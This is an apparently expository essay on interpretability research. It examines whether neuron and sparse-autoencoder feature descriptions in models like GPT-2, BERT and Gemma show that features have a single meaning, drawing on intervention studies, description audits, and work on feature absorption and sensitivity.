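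| Argument | What the researchers found | Would a predictive description supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimized to make a neuron fire contain curves | No |
| Dataset examples | Real images that strongly activate a neuron contain curves at the expected orientation | Yes |
| Synthetic examples | Artificial curves activate the neurons as expected, while straight lines and sharp corners don't do so strongly | Yes, if the test includes artificial inputs |
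| Joint tuning | As an image rotates, one neuron stops firing and the next one starts | Partly, if each description specifies an orientation |
| Implementation | The weights leading into a neuron form a recognizable method for detecting curves | No |
| Use | Later neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the curve detectors as expected | No |
| Handwritten circuit | Neurons with weights set by hand behave much like the originals | No |

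*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the artificial neurons in the handwritten circuit with the natural neurons on synthetic curves of various sizes and orientations, and found that they responded similarly. This supports the account of how the network detects curves, but it doesn't show how the network uses the result.

Only the argument from use concerns the neurons' effects on the rest of the network. It relies on the weights that connect the curve detectors to later neurons, so it provides evidence of use without an intervention. The best evidence against a second meaning comes from the images that activate the neurons and the weights that lead into them. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of another cause of firing in those weights, but they didn't understand many of the smaller ones and couldn't rule out that a rare second kind of image also activates the neurons.

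Evidence from inside the network can also support a description that predicts activations only moderately well. In a follow-up study, a team member sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated one of the neurons. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for only about 55% of the neuron's average activation. But when the team traced which earlier neurons had caused the other firings, many of those images turned out to contain faint curves the labeler had missed. In a score based on those labels, the labeler's mistakes would have looked like faults in the neuron or the description.

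This work took months for about ten neurons, so nobody could do it by hand for millions of SAE features. The seven arguments are a good standard for a few important features, but they can't replace automated scoring.

### One meaning and no effect

A feature can respond to exactly one thing and have no effect at all. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that makes this easy to see. Its input is a number *x*, its three hidden units have the activations

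$$(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,\,0,\,x)$$

and its output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The description "the input" predicts *h*₁ perfectly, and *h*₁ responds to nothing else. But *h*₁ has a weight of 0 in the output, so intervening on it cannot change the output.

Large models have many directions along which a feature could track a single concept without affecting the model's output. For example, each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, whose activations are multiplied by a matrix that produces only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 independent directions, or three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the result.

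A feature can also have a clear effect and several meanings. Suppose a neuron fires on both cats and cars and feeds two later neurons, one for pets and one for traffic. A test using only cats would find the expected effect on the pet neuron but wouldn't reveal that the original neuron also responds to cars. Evidence that the network uses a feature therefore isn't necessarily evidence that the feature has a single meaning, or vice versa.

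Supporters of the causal requirement can reply that "meaning" should refer to what a feature contributes to the network's computation, in which case *h*₁ has no meaning. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes "monosemantic" describe a feature's role in the computation instead of the number of concepts the feature responds to. The better definition probably depends on the purpose. A feature that the network ignores can still be used to detect legal text, but editing the model requires a feature that affects its output.

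### When an intervention does nothing

If several parts of a network store the same information, removing it from one of them may not change the output. In most of their tests, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in BERT's second layer to 0 without causing more errors, and 200 to 300 in the later layers they tested. Some of those neurons may still have carried useful information, because the remaining neurons may have been enough to make up for their loss.

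Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because the network may compensate for the loss. Makelov and colleagues cite work on backup components, which are normally inactive but become active when researchers disable another component. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single GPT-2 neuron changed the model's behavior as the neuron's description would predict. This is weak evidence about how many concepts any one neuron responds to, because concepts may be spread over many neurons.

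The result also depends on the type of intervention. Ablating the same 50 neurons for Spanish gender raised the error rate to only 1%. When Antverg and Belinkov instead shifted the neurons' activations from the average for one gender toward the average for the other, the error rate was 49%. So the ablation result didn't mean that the neurons were irrelevant. But the shift moved the highest-ranked neuron by eight times the difference between the two averages, and the others by smaller multiples, so some of the resulting activations were probably far outside their normal range.

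### When the output is right for the wrong reason

Changing an activation can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this is common across many intervention methods. This is sometimes harmless because the unusual part of the activations has no effect on later layers. In other cases, the change activates a route through the network that is never active on normal inputs, yet the output still matches the researcher's hypothesis.

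The tiny network shows how this can happen. Suppose we want to replace the input 3 with 5. The hidden activations for 3 are (3, 0, 3), and changing *h*₃ to 5 gives the output 5, as it should. Now consider a direction that combines the other two units equally, **d** = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Along this direction, the activations for the two inputs have the values 3/√2 and 5/√2. An interchange therefore gives

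$$(3,0,3)+\frac{5-3}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2}=(4,1,3)$$

The output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. But *h*₁ has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ is always 0 on real inputs. The direction gets its information from *h*₁ but affects the output through *h*₂, which the network never normally connects to *h*₁.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then gives some milk to someone, and it should complete the sentence with "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in one layer so that swapping its value would make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. They then measured how much each intervention reduced the model's average preference for the correct name:

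| What the researchers replaced | Reduction in preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| All the layer's neuron activations | −8% |
| The trained direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
| A trained direction in the model's main stream of activations | 140.7% |
| The causally connected part of that direction | 127.5% |

Replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct preference, but replacing a single direction within it nearly halved that preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. The direction in the main stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same step, which suggests that the model does use it.

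Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitively good explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection is partly convincing for the tiny network because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, we could describe its hidden units in rotated coordinates, and the misleading direction would then play the role of the genuine one. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss this way, because the whole layer has very little of the effect that one direction in it seems to have.

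This illusion may be less common for SAE features, because an SAE learns directions that reconstruct activations, whereas Makelov and colleagues optimized their direction to change the output. But SAE training doesn't rule out a direction that combines an ignored part with a normally inactive one, so the check that removes the ignored part is still worthwhile.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models to test how well researchers can detect such cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers didn't change. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions depended on them. In one task, the models had to continue phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

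Liu and Chen measured the distance from each changed activation to the nearest normal one. On the "he" or "she" task, the misleading interventions, which succeeded through a hidden pathway, tended to stay closer to normal than successful interventions that didn't use one. In a pair with one of each, the chance that the misleading one was farther from normal was 0.21 to 0.46, depending on the model and the type of pathway. It would be 0.5 if distance were unrelated to the use of a hidden pathway. An activation that is close to normal at the point of intervention therefore doesn't guarantee that the network is working normally.

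A better check is to examine later neurons. Liu and Chen limited these neurons to the values they take in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This separated the two kinds of success well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, with scores of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

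In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neuron activity outside the normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, on a task about whether a verb should be singular or plural, about 30% of the successes relied on such activity when Liu and Chen searched for directions that worked while excluding those most likely to carry the genuine signal. A researcher who keeps searching until some intervention works is therefore more likely to be misled than one who tests a feature chosen in advance.

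## How the best-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 neurons fared under audit

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had published for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, both by predicting activations and by changing them. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, had a description with a simulation score of at least 0.8, and the first experiment used a random 300 of these. Other researchers were already relying on such scores. Lee and colleagues, for example, tested mostly neurons with high scores, which they took to mean that the descriptions were highly accurate.

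### Sentences written to catch mistakes

A phrase like "years between 2000 and 2003" has to become a list of strings before anyone can count its errors. The full list is endless, since it includes "the year before 2002" as well as "2001", so Huang and colleagues worked with samples. They built two sets of sentences for each neuron:

1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each one. If the neuron didn't fire on the word, the description had predicted a firing that did not happen.
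2. The researchers searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron did fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each word fit the description. If it didn't, the description had missed a firing.

They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and left out the incorrect and ambiguous ones. Leaving out the ambiguous sentences probably improved the descriptions' results, since many of the descriptions are vague.

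The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. Huang and colleagues combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.50}{0.64 + 0.50} \approx 0.56$$

Descriptions paired with the wrong neurons had an F1 of 0, so the correctly paired ones contain a lot of information. But they are much less accurate than their simulation scores suggest. If the same precision and recall held in ordinary text, and all firings were equally strong, the simulation score would be about √(0.64 × 0.50), or 0.57.

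The recall figure depends on how many sentences each set contains, because every word in the first set fits the description by design and any firing on those words raises recall. It therefore doesn't estimate the share of a neuron's firings in ordinary text that its description covers, and that share could well be lower.

Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, which is hard to distinguish from no relation in a sample of this size. All 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to hide a correlation. Huang and colleagues didn't audit any low-scoring neurons, so their result doesn't show whether a neuron with a score of 0.9 is better described than one with a score of 0.1.

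The audit also counted any activation above zero as firing. A trace of activity on an unrelated word lowered recall as much as a strong response did, whereas the simulation score hardly registers weak activity. One of the study's additional results suggests that this was not the main problem. Huang and colleagues fitted a rule of the form

$$w\,a + b > 0$$

to each neuron's activation *a*, choosing *w* and *b* so that the result carried as much information as possible about whether a word fit the description. For a single neuron, this mostly amounts to replacing zero with a better threshold. The F1 score rose only from 0.56 to 0.60.

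Applying the rule to 16 neurons with similar descriptions raised it to 0.73, but 16 neurons picked at random from a layer reached 0.69. Much of the information about these concepts seems to be available almost anywhere in the layer.

### What the neurons fired on instead

One neuron is described as "days of the week". It fires on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence about grocery shopping. It also fires consistently on internet platforms such as Google and Facebook when they follow the word "on", and the days it fails to fire on don't follow "on". It may therefore respond partly to grammar, although it doesn't require a preceding "on", since it fires on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening".

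Another neuron, described as "years, specifically four-digit years", fires on "1959" in a sentence about Castro but not on "2003" in a different sentence.

For a neuron described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one adjective, such as a pandemic with a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron fired about as strongly on the large changes as on the small ones. The description misses the large changes, but this gives little reason to think the neuron has two unrelated meanings, because the short phrase "the size of a change" covers both. The researchers also inspected by hand 100 descriptions that missed some firings. At least six of these missed the opposite of the concept they named.

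A wrong description can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Huang and colleagues print a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 to judge whether 20 words fit the description "color-related words". The neuron had apparently fired on these words. GPT-3.5 accepted "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue". The words it rejected include "los", "san", "phoenix", "hawaii", "north", "south", "central" and "long". Many words in both groups are parts of American place names, so "color" may have been a poor guess. But the 20 words also include "opened" and "grandchildren", and no obvious phrase covers them all.

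Most of the missed firings matter more for the criterion, because they were unrelated to the description but formed coherent concepts of their own, as we would expect from a polysemantic neuron. Huang and colleagues give no count for this group, and they judged coherence by eye. Still, second meanings were not hard to find, even though they had started from the neurons with the best descriptions available.

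### The neuron that fires only on "2000"

How could descriptions with so many errors have scored so well? Huang and colleagues explain this with an invented neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". In their own test, about half of the sentences written to fit the description would contain "2001", so its precision would be 0.5. The original simulation score used only five top excerpts and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000". If "2001" doesn't appear in the random five, the description makes no mistakes there. When a share *n* of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

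$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

Huang and colleagues say only that *n* could be extremely small. We can estimate it from a database of word frequencies, *rspeer/wordfreq* (2022). Its documentation, copied at Ecosyste.ms, puts "2022" at 5.15 in every 100,000 English words. Its formula for years, which appears in Docs.rs' *wordfreq 0.2.3*, gives 2022 the same frequency as 2019 and lowers the figure by about 1.9% for each earlier year. This makes "2001" about 37 words in a million. An excerpt of 64 tokens has roughly 48 words, so

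$$n \approx 48 \times 0.000037 \approx 0.0018, \qquad 1-(1-n)^5 \approx 0.009$$

The random excerpts therefore have a chance of less than 1% of exposing the mistake.

This calculation leaves out the five top excerpts, and text that mentions 2000 is more likely than other text to mention 2001. If one in twenty such excerpts did, the chance that "2001" appears in the top five would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and a perfect score would be less certain than Huang and colleagues imply.

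But the neuron would still pass. If it fires once in each top excerpt, always with the same strength, then a single "2001" adds one false positive to five correct predictions, and the score falls only to about √(5/6), or 0.91. The score would drop below 0.8 only with three or more false positives.

A large enough sample of random text would reveal the error. By the same formula, "2000" is about as common as "2001", so in such a sample the description would have a precision of 0.5 and a simulation score of about 0.71. But the sample would need about 140,000 words, or 2,900 excerpts instead of ten, to contain even five occurrences of "2000".

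The example concerns false alarms. Researchers at EleutherAI raised a similar concern, warning that simulation scoring is biased toward recall and that random counterexamples test precision only weakly. In the audit, though, recall was worse than precision. The original score tests recall mainly at the top of the activation range, where a weaker second meaning doesn't appear.

According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues knew that a polysemantic neuron might have no simple description. They reported scores that included top excerpts partly to see how the method would perform if polysemanticity had been solved. Scores designed around that assumption are a poor way to test it. When OpenAI published the descriptions, it also warned that even high-scoring ones might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, but the audit's sentences about music classes and grocery shopping were not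 especially unfamiliar.

The audit shows that a score of 0.8 on ten excerpts, though commonly treated as accurate prediction, doesn't establish it. This doesn't refute the strict criterion, which requires accurate prediction on new inputs. Most of these descriptions don't meet that requirement by the audit's standard, so the criterion doesn't apply to their neurons. Huang and colleagues exposed the errors with a better test of prediction, and they don't report a neuron that had two meanings even though its description passed that test.

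The error rates may not apply to SAE features, which should be less polysemantic than neurons. The sampling problem also applies to them, however, and EleutherAI expected the weakness of recall-based tests to become more serious as features become sparser and more specific.

There is also some direct evidence that features often fail to fire where they should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated new texts similar to those that activate a feature and checked whether the feature fired on them. Human judges could not tell the new texts from the originals, yet many interpretable features often failed to fire. The features' average performance also fell as SAEs became wider. This test resembles the precision half of the audit, but it starts from example texts instead of a description.

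### Choosing neurons by their descriptions

The second experiment tested whether descriptions identify the neurons that a model uses for a task. Huang and colleagues expected concepts to be spread over many neurons, so they grouped neurons with similar descriptions. Six concepts covered 27% of the descriptions, and each concept had two tasks. The averages below are based on the 6,400 neurons in each layer.

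| Concept | Share of all descriptions | Average neurons per layer | One of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | 832 | Convert miles to kilometers |
| Verbs | 9% | 576 | Put a verb in the past tense |
| Locations | 4% | 256 | Name a country's capital |
| Names of people | 1% | 64 | Choose the pronoun for a name |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | 19 | Name the next day of the week |
| Plural endings | 0.1% | 6 | Choose a verb to match a plural noun |

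For each task, the researchers formed 256 random pairs from at least 30 inputs that the model handled correctly. They performed interchange interventions on a whole group of neurons at once and counted how often the model gave the other input's answer. They intervened at the word in question in the first 24 layers and at the last token in later layers.

They ranked the neurons in three ways and replaced between 1% and 100% of them. One ranking used the scores of descriptions that matched the concept. Another used activations directly, favoring neurons that were active on the concept's tokens in the test inputs and inactive on the others. The third was random.

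Choosing neurons by description had about as much effect as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where descriptions did better than chance. Ranking neurons by their activations worked far better throughout. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking, or about 1,280, accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing them all. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone who used the descriptions to decide which weights to edit would do about as well by picking neurons at random.

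This result is a fair warning to anyone editing a model, but it is weaker evidence about well-described neurons than the first experiment. The smallest selection was 1% of a layer, or 64 neurons. An average layer has only about 35 neurons whose descriptions scored 0.8 or more, on any subject. Most of the selected neurons must therefore have had descriptions already known to be mediocre or poor. For time expressions and plural endings, an average layer has fewer than 64 neurons whose descriptions mention the concept. Numbers, the one concept with a better result, also have the most matching descriptions, although verbs have nearly as many and showed no such advantage.

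The ranking by activations chose neurons using only records of when they fired, without any interventions, and still found groups with large effects. It had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves. Even so, the result suggests that activation records do contain information about a neuron's role, and that much of this information is lost when a language model turns a handful of excerpts into a phrase.

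Atkinson and Feucht describe an earlier causal test by Bills and colleagues, who replaced a neuron's activations with the ones predicted from its description. They compared the resulting change in the model's output with the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average, and found that the simulation score was a reasonable proxy for the result. This test is easier to pass than an interchange, because the predicted activations only have to preserve the neuron's normal contribution, however small, whereas an interchange has to change the model's answer.

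Huang and colleagues found no individual neuron that met this requirement in any task, so even a neuron with a perfect description and exactly one meaning would presumably have failed.

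## Which texts and activation levels a description must predict

Whether a feature meets the criterion can depend on which new texts are used to test the description, as Huang and colleagues' audit showed. The most permissive test uses only more text from the collection that provided the explainer's examples. A stricter test adds other kinds of text, such as novels if the examples came from news reports. The strictest test also adds text written to make the description fail.

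The permissive rule follows ordinary statistical practice and estimates how well the description will do on similar text. But a feature's meaning shouldn't depend on which collection of text a researcher happened to use. The strictest rule can go too far, because a long enough search can probably find some odd string that makes almost any feature fire but would never appear in normal use. Researchers also have to decide whether a description must predict weak activations or only strong ones.

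### One neuron in several collections

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied the final layer of BERT, which represents each sentence with 768 activations. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they looked at the sentences in each collection that activated it most.

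The Quora sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly are questions about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton. The top sentences from the question-answering passages start with a date and describe an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, a character takes something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections might well have called the neuron monosemantic.

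To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators judged sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the layer, or sentences drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
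| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top sentences is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier can usually identify a sentence's collection from its activations. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along a direction may resemble one another whatever the direction represents. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns. One reported 0.56 per set and another reported 1.6.

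Some neurons did track the same thing in all four collections. For 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether a token's frequency steadily rose or fell as a neuron's activation increased. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four collections, but that is far more than the roughly 0.06% expected if the collections were unrelated.

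Nobody used "questions about songs" to predict neuron 221's activations on new Quora questions, so the study doesn't show a description passing the criterion on one collection and failing on another. Different patterns can also be instances of one broader concept. For example, a neuron for place names might respond to Indian cities on Quora and American cities on Wikipedia. But it is hard to think of a short phrase that covers the meaning of songs, dated events and objects taken from pockets.

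Merging the collections might not reveal all of a neuron's patterns. In 62% of the comparisons between two collections, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap. In those cases, the top ten sentences of the merged pair would all come from one collection, and an explainer given only those sentences would miss whatever the neuron responds to in the other.

### Weaker activations

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, the researchers measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations. They set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to 0 and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss on every image in a test collection of 50,000. An image's impact *I*(*x*) is the average of the neuron's contributions to accuracy and to lowering the loss, each as a fraction of the network's total. For the share β of images that activate the neuron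 most strongly, they define

$$\text{Top Impact}(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top }\beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I(x)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, this would simply equal β.

| Images included, strongest first | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% (1,000 images) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
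| 10% (5,000 images) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% (25,000 images) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly each contribute, on average, nearly eight times as much to its effect as a typical image, but together they account for only 1.5% of that effect. Some popular methods base a description on 15 to 100 images.

These percentages probably don't carry over to SAE features. An SAE feature is already at 0 on almost all tokens, so its whole measured effect comes from the few on which it fires, though many of those firings may still be weak. The measure also sums absolute values, so slight effects on thousands of images don't cancel out even if some help the network and others harm it.

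A description can miss some of what a neuron responds to, as with the snow-and-dogs neuron mentioned earlier, number 136 in the last group of layers. The researchers divided its activation range into eight equal bands and counted the kinds of images in each. Snowmobiles, skis and sleds fill the upper bands, while dog-like animals appear lower down. The older methods they compared found only the snow. The two roles may be somewhat related, since the image collection has a class for dog sleds, but "snow and skiing" still describes the lower bands poorly. Such a description can score well without mentioning dogs because correlation gives strong activations more weight.

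Weak activations don't always reveal a second meaning. The bird neuron described earlier, from the same part of the network, responds mostly to one concept across its activation range.

Testing a description over the whole range of activations is expensive because someone has to decide which inputs fit it. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that labeling 50,000 images for a single description would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but can easily miss a rare concept.

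Their solution is to sample unevenly and then correct for it. A separate model estimates which images are likely to affect the correlation most, and the researchers mostly draw from those, with a fifth of the sampling left to chance. If *p*(*x*) is an image's probability under uniform sampling and *q*(*x*) its probability under the uneven scheme, they estimate the correlation from *n* images as

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

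where *ā* is the activation and *c̄* the human label, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An image that is ten times as likely to be in the sample counts a tenth as much.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of two image networks, with descriptions from five methods. The best method's average correlation was only about 0.2, and a correlation of 0.2 leaves 96% of the variance unexplained. Methods that use large language models to describe strongly activating images did no better than simpler ones, which they mostly blame on descriptions that were too specific to those images. Raters mislabeled about 23% of images, which probably lowered the correlations somewhat despite a statistical correction.

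Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of the paper, that language-model methods might do better on SAE features because these are more monosemantic and are better described by the inputs that activate them most strongly. This may be true, but it can't justify testing SAE features only on strong activations when the test is meant to find out whether they have one meaning.

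### Silent on "short"

Inputs on which a feature should fire but doesn't are harder to notice than weak activations, which can show up in a search for inputs that activate the feature.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, searched the language model Gemma 2 2B for SAE features that detect a word's first letter. One feature fires on most words that start with S and detects them with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a classifier trained on the model's activations correctly identifies its first letter.

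A different feature fires on "short" and its variants. To test whether this feature also carries information about the word's first letter, the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and compared its score for "S" with its average score for the other letters. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the difference by more than 6 points, while switching off any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. After the researchers removed the part of the feature's direction that represents "starts with S", switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

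Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the more specific feature takes over part of the general one's role. Training for sparsity encourages it whenever one concept always comes with another. "Short" always starts with S, so an SAE that uses separate features for the word and its first letter has to activate both. If it stores both pieces of information in the direction for "short", it needs to activate only one feature.

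Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, restate the derivation in a compact form. Let **u** be the network's direction for "starts with S" and **v** its direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. The SAE has two features:

$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((\mathbf{u}-\delta\mathbf{v})\cdot\mathbf{x}\big), \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

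Their directions for rebuilding the activations are **d**₁ = **u** and **d**₂ = **v** + δ**u**, where δ is between 0 and 1 and sets the amount of absorption.

| Word | Activations **x** | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't start with S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts with S, but isn't "short" | **u** | 1 | 0 | **u** |
| "short" | **u** + **v** | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)**u** + **v** + δ**u** = **u** + **v** |

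The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If "short" makes up a share *q* of the words and other S words a share *r*, the average sum of activations, which the sparsity term penalizes, is

$$q(2-\delta) + r$$

This falls steadily as δ rises. At δ = 1 the feature for S words does not activate on "short", and this does not increase the reconstruction error.

Shi and colleagues point out that the derivation covers only one family of solutions and doesn't prove that the best possible SAE absorbs. The derivation also lets **d**₂ grow longer than one, which most SAEs don't allow, but the result doesn't depend on this. If we shrink **d**₂ to length one, *f*₂ must rise to √(1 + δ²) to keep the reconstruction perfect. The sum for "short" is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 without absorption to about 1.41 with full absorption.

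Chanin and colleagues observed the effect when they trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known concepts. An SAE recovered all four when the concepts occurred independently. They then made one concept, present in 5% of examples, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept did not activate when the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the common concept's examples.

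When the strength of the common concept varied, absorption was often only partial. The feature's activation was 1.00 when the common concept occurred alone and 0.22 when both concepts occurred at the same strength. A weak activation can therefore come from a clear case of the feature's main concept, rather than from noise or a second meaning.

In Gemma 2 2B, the average absorption rate for first letters reached about 0.35 in some SAEs, and it was higher in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active features. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the classifier recognizes correctly. Shi and colleagues note that the rate depends on hand-set thresholds and has no estimate of false positives. Chanin and colleagues consider it an underestimate because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed information. These results come from one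 spelling task, so we don't know how common absorption is for concepts such as legal terms.

Chanin and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of words that start with S, and they count its failures to fire on some of those words as low recall. When we test the description "words that start with S" instead, the same failures lower its precision, because "short" fits the description but the feature doesn't fire on it. A few random excerpts will often miss such exceptions, just as they seldom contained "2001" in Huang and colleagues' example.

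The feature for S words could still be monosemantic, since it may fire only on S words. But the description of the feature for "short" can perfectly predict which inputs activate it even though the feature's direction carries information about both a word and a letter.

### Writing similar texts

Chanin and colleagues knew which concept to test, because every word has a first letter. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, the researchers looked for silent cases without naming a concept at all:

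1. They searched 2 million tokens of text for 15 examples that activate a feature, ten of them among its strongest, and kept ten tokens on each side of the activating token.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, read the examples and wrote ten new texts with the same properties.
3. They ran the new texts through the network. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts on which it fires.

The instructions included no description because, in early trials, adding an automatically generated one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. This apparently happened because some descriptions were too general.

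Poor sensitivity is a problem for a minority of well-described features. In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of those tested scored at least 0.9 on the usual automated test of their descriptions. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of their ten new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. Ten texts give only a rough estimate of each feature's sensitivity, but chance doesn't explain the low results. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.87 and the texts were independent, only about seven of the 1,347 would fire on half or fewer.

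Human judges compared the generated texts with a feature's real examples to check whether flaws in the texts explained why some failed to activate the feature. They rated 79% of the texts that failed as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. Only one of the 62 texts that failed seemed unrelated to the examples.

This is good evidence that the features don't activate on texts that look right to people, but it doesn't show that those texts contain what the features respond to. The judges and the language model saw the same kind of examples, so they could all have missed the same narrower condition. If a feature fires on "watermelon" only in sentences about food, and every example is about food, a reader may reasonably accept a sentence about a watermelon-carrying contest even though the feature wouldn't fire on it.

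Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The researchers found that sensitivity also fell with size in seven other types of SAE. Absorption may be part of the reason, since a larger SAE has more specific features that can activate in place of general ones.

The comparison excluded features that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the examples. This removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger one. The results therefore apply mainly to common features that depend on nearby words.

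### Firing outside the description and silence inside it

A feature with a second meaning activates on inputs that the description doesn't cover. If the feature instead fails to activate on inputs that do match the description, it usually responds to something narrower than the description states, which may still be a single concept.

The simulation score can't distinguish these cases. By the earlier formula for rare features with equally strong firings, a feature scores about 0.71 if it fires on everything the description covers and equally often on something else. A feature that fires on only half of what the description covers, and on nothing else, also scores about 0.71. The criterion would treat the two features alike, although only the first gives us reason to suspect a second meaning.

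The type of error is still only a clue. We also have to see how the description must change to fit the feature. Suppose the description is "musical instruments":

| What the feature fires on | Error | Corrected description |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and scalpels | Fires outside | "musical instruments or scalpels" |
| Instruments, sheet music and music stands | Fires outside | "things musicians use" |
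| Only stringed instruments | Silent inside | "stringed instruments" |
| Only violins and drums | Silent inside | "violins or drums" |

If a feature fires on texts outside its description, the description may only be too narrow, as with the sheet music. Silence on texts that the description covers can also show that a broad phrase was hiding two separate meanings, as with the violins and drums. So we can't ignore silence altogether, even when we only want to know how many meanings a feature has. Otherwise a description as broad as "physical objects" would make all four of these features look monosemantic.

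Absorption produces features that don't fit neatly into this table. "Words that start with S, except 'short'" describes one concept with an exception, and the full list of exceptions may be long. Chanin and colleagues would not call such a feature interpretable, because it doesn't behave as it appears to. But exceptions are not a second concept, so we can reject the description without concluding that the feature is polysemantic.

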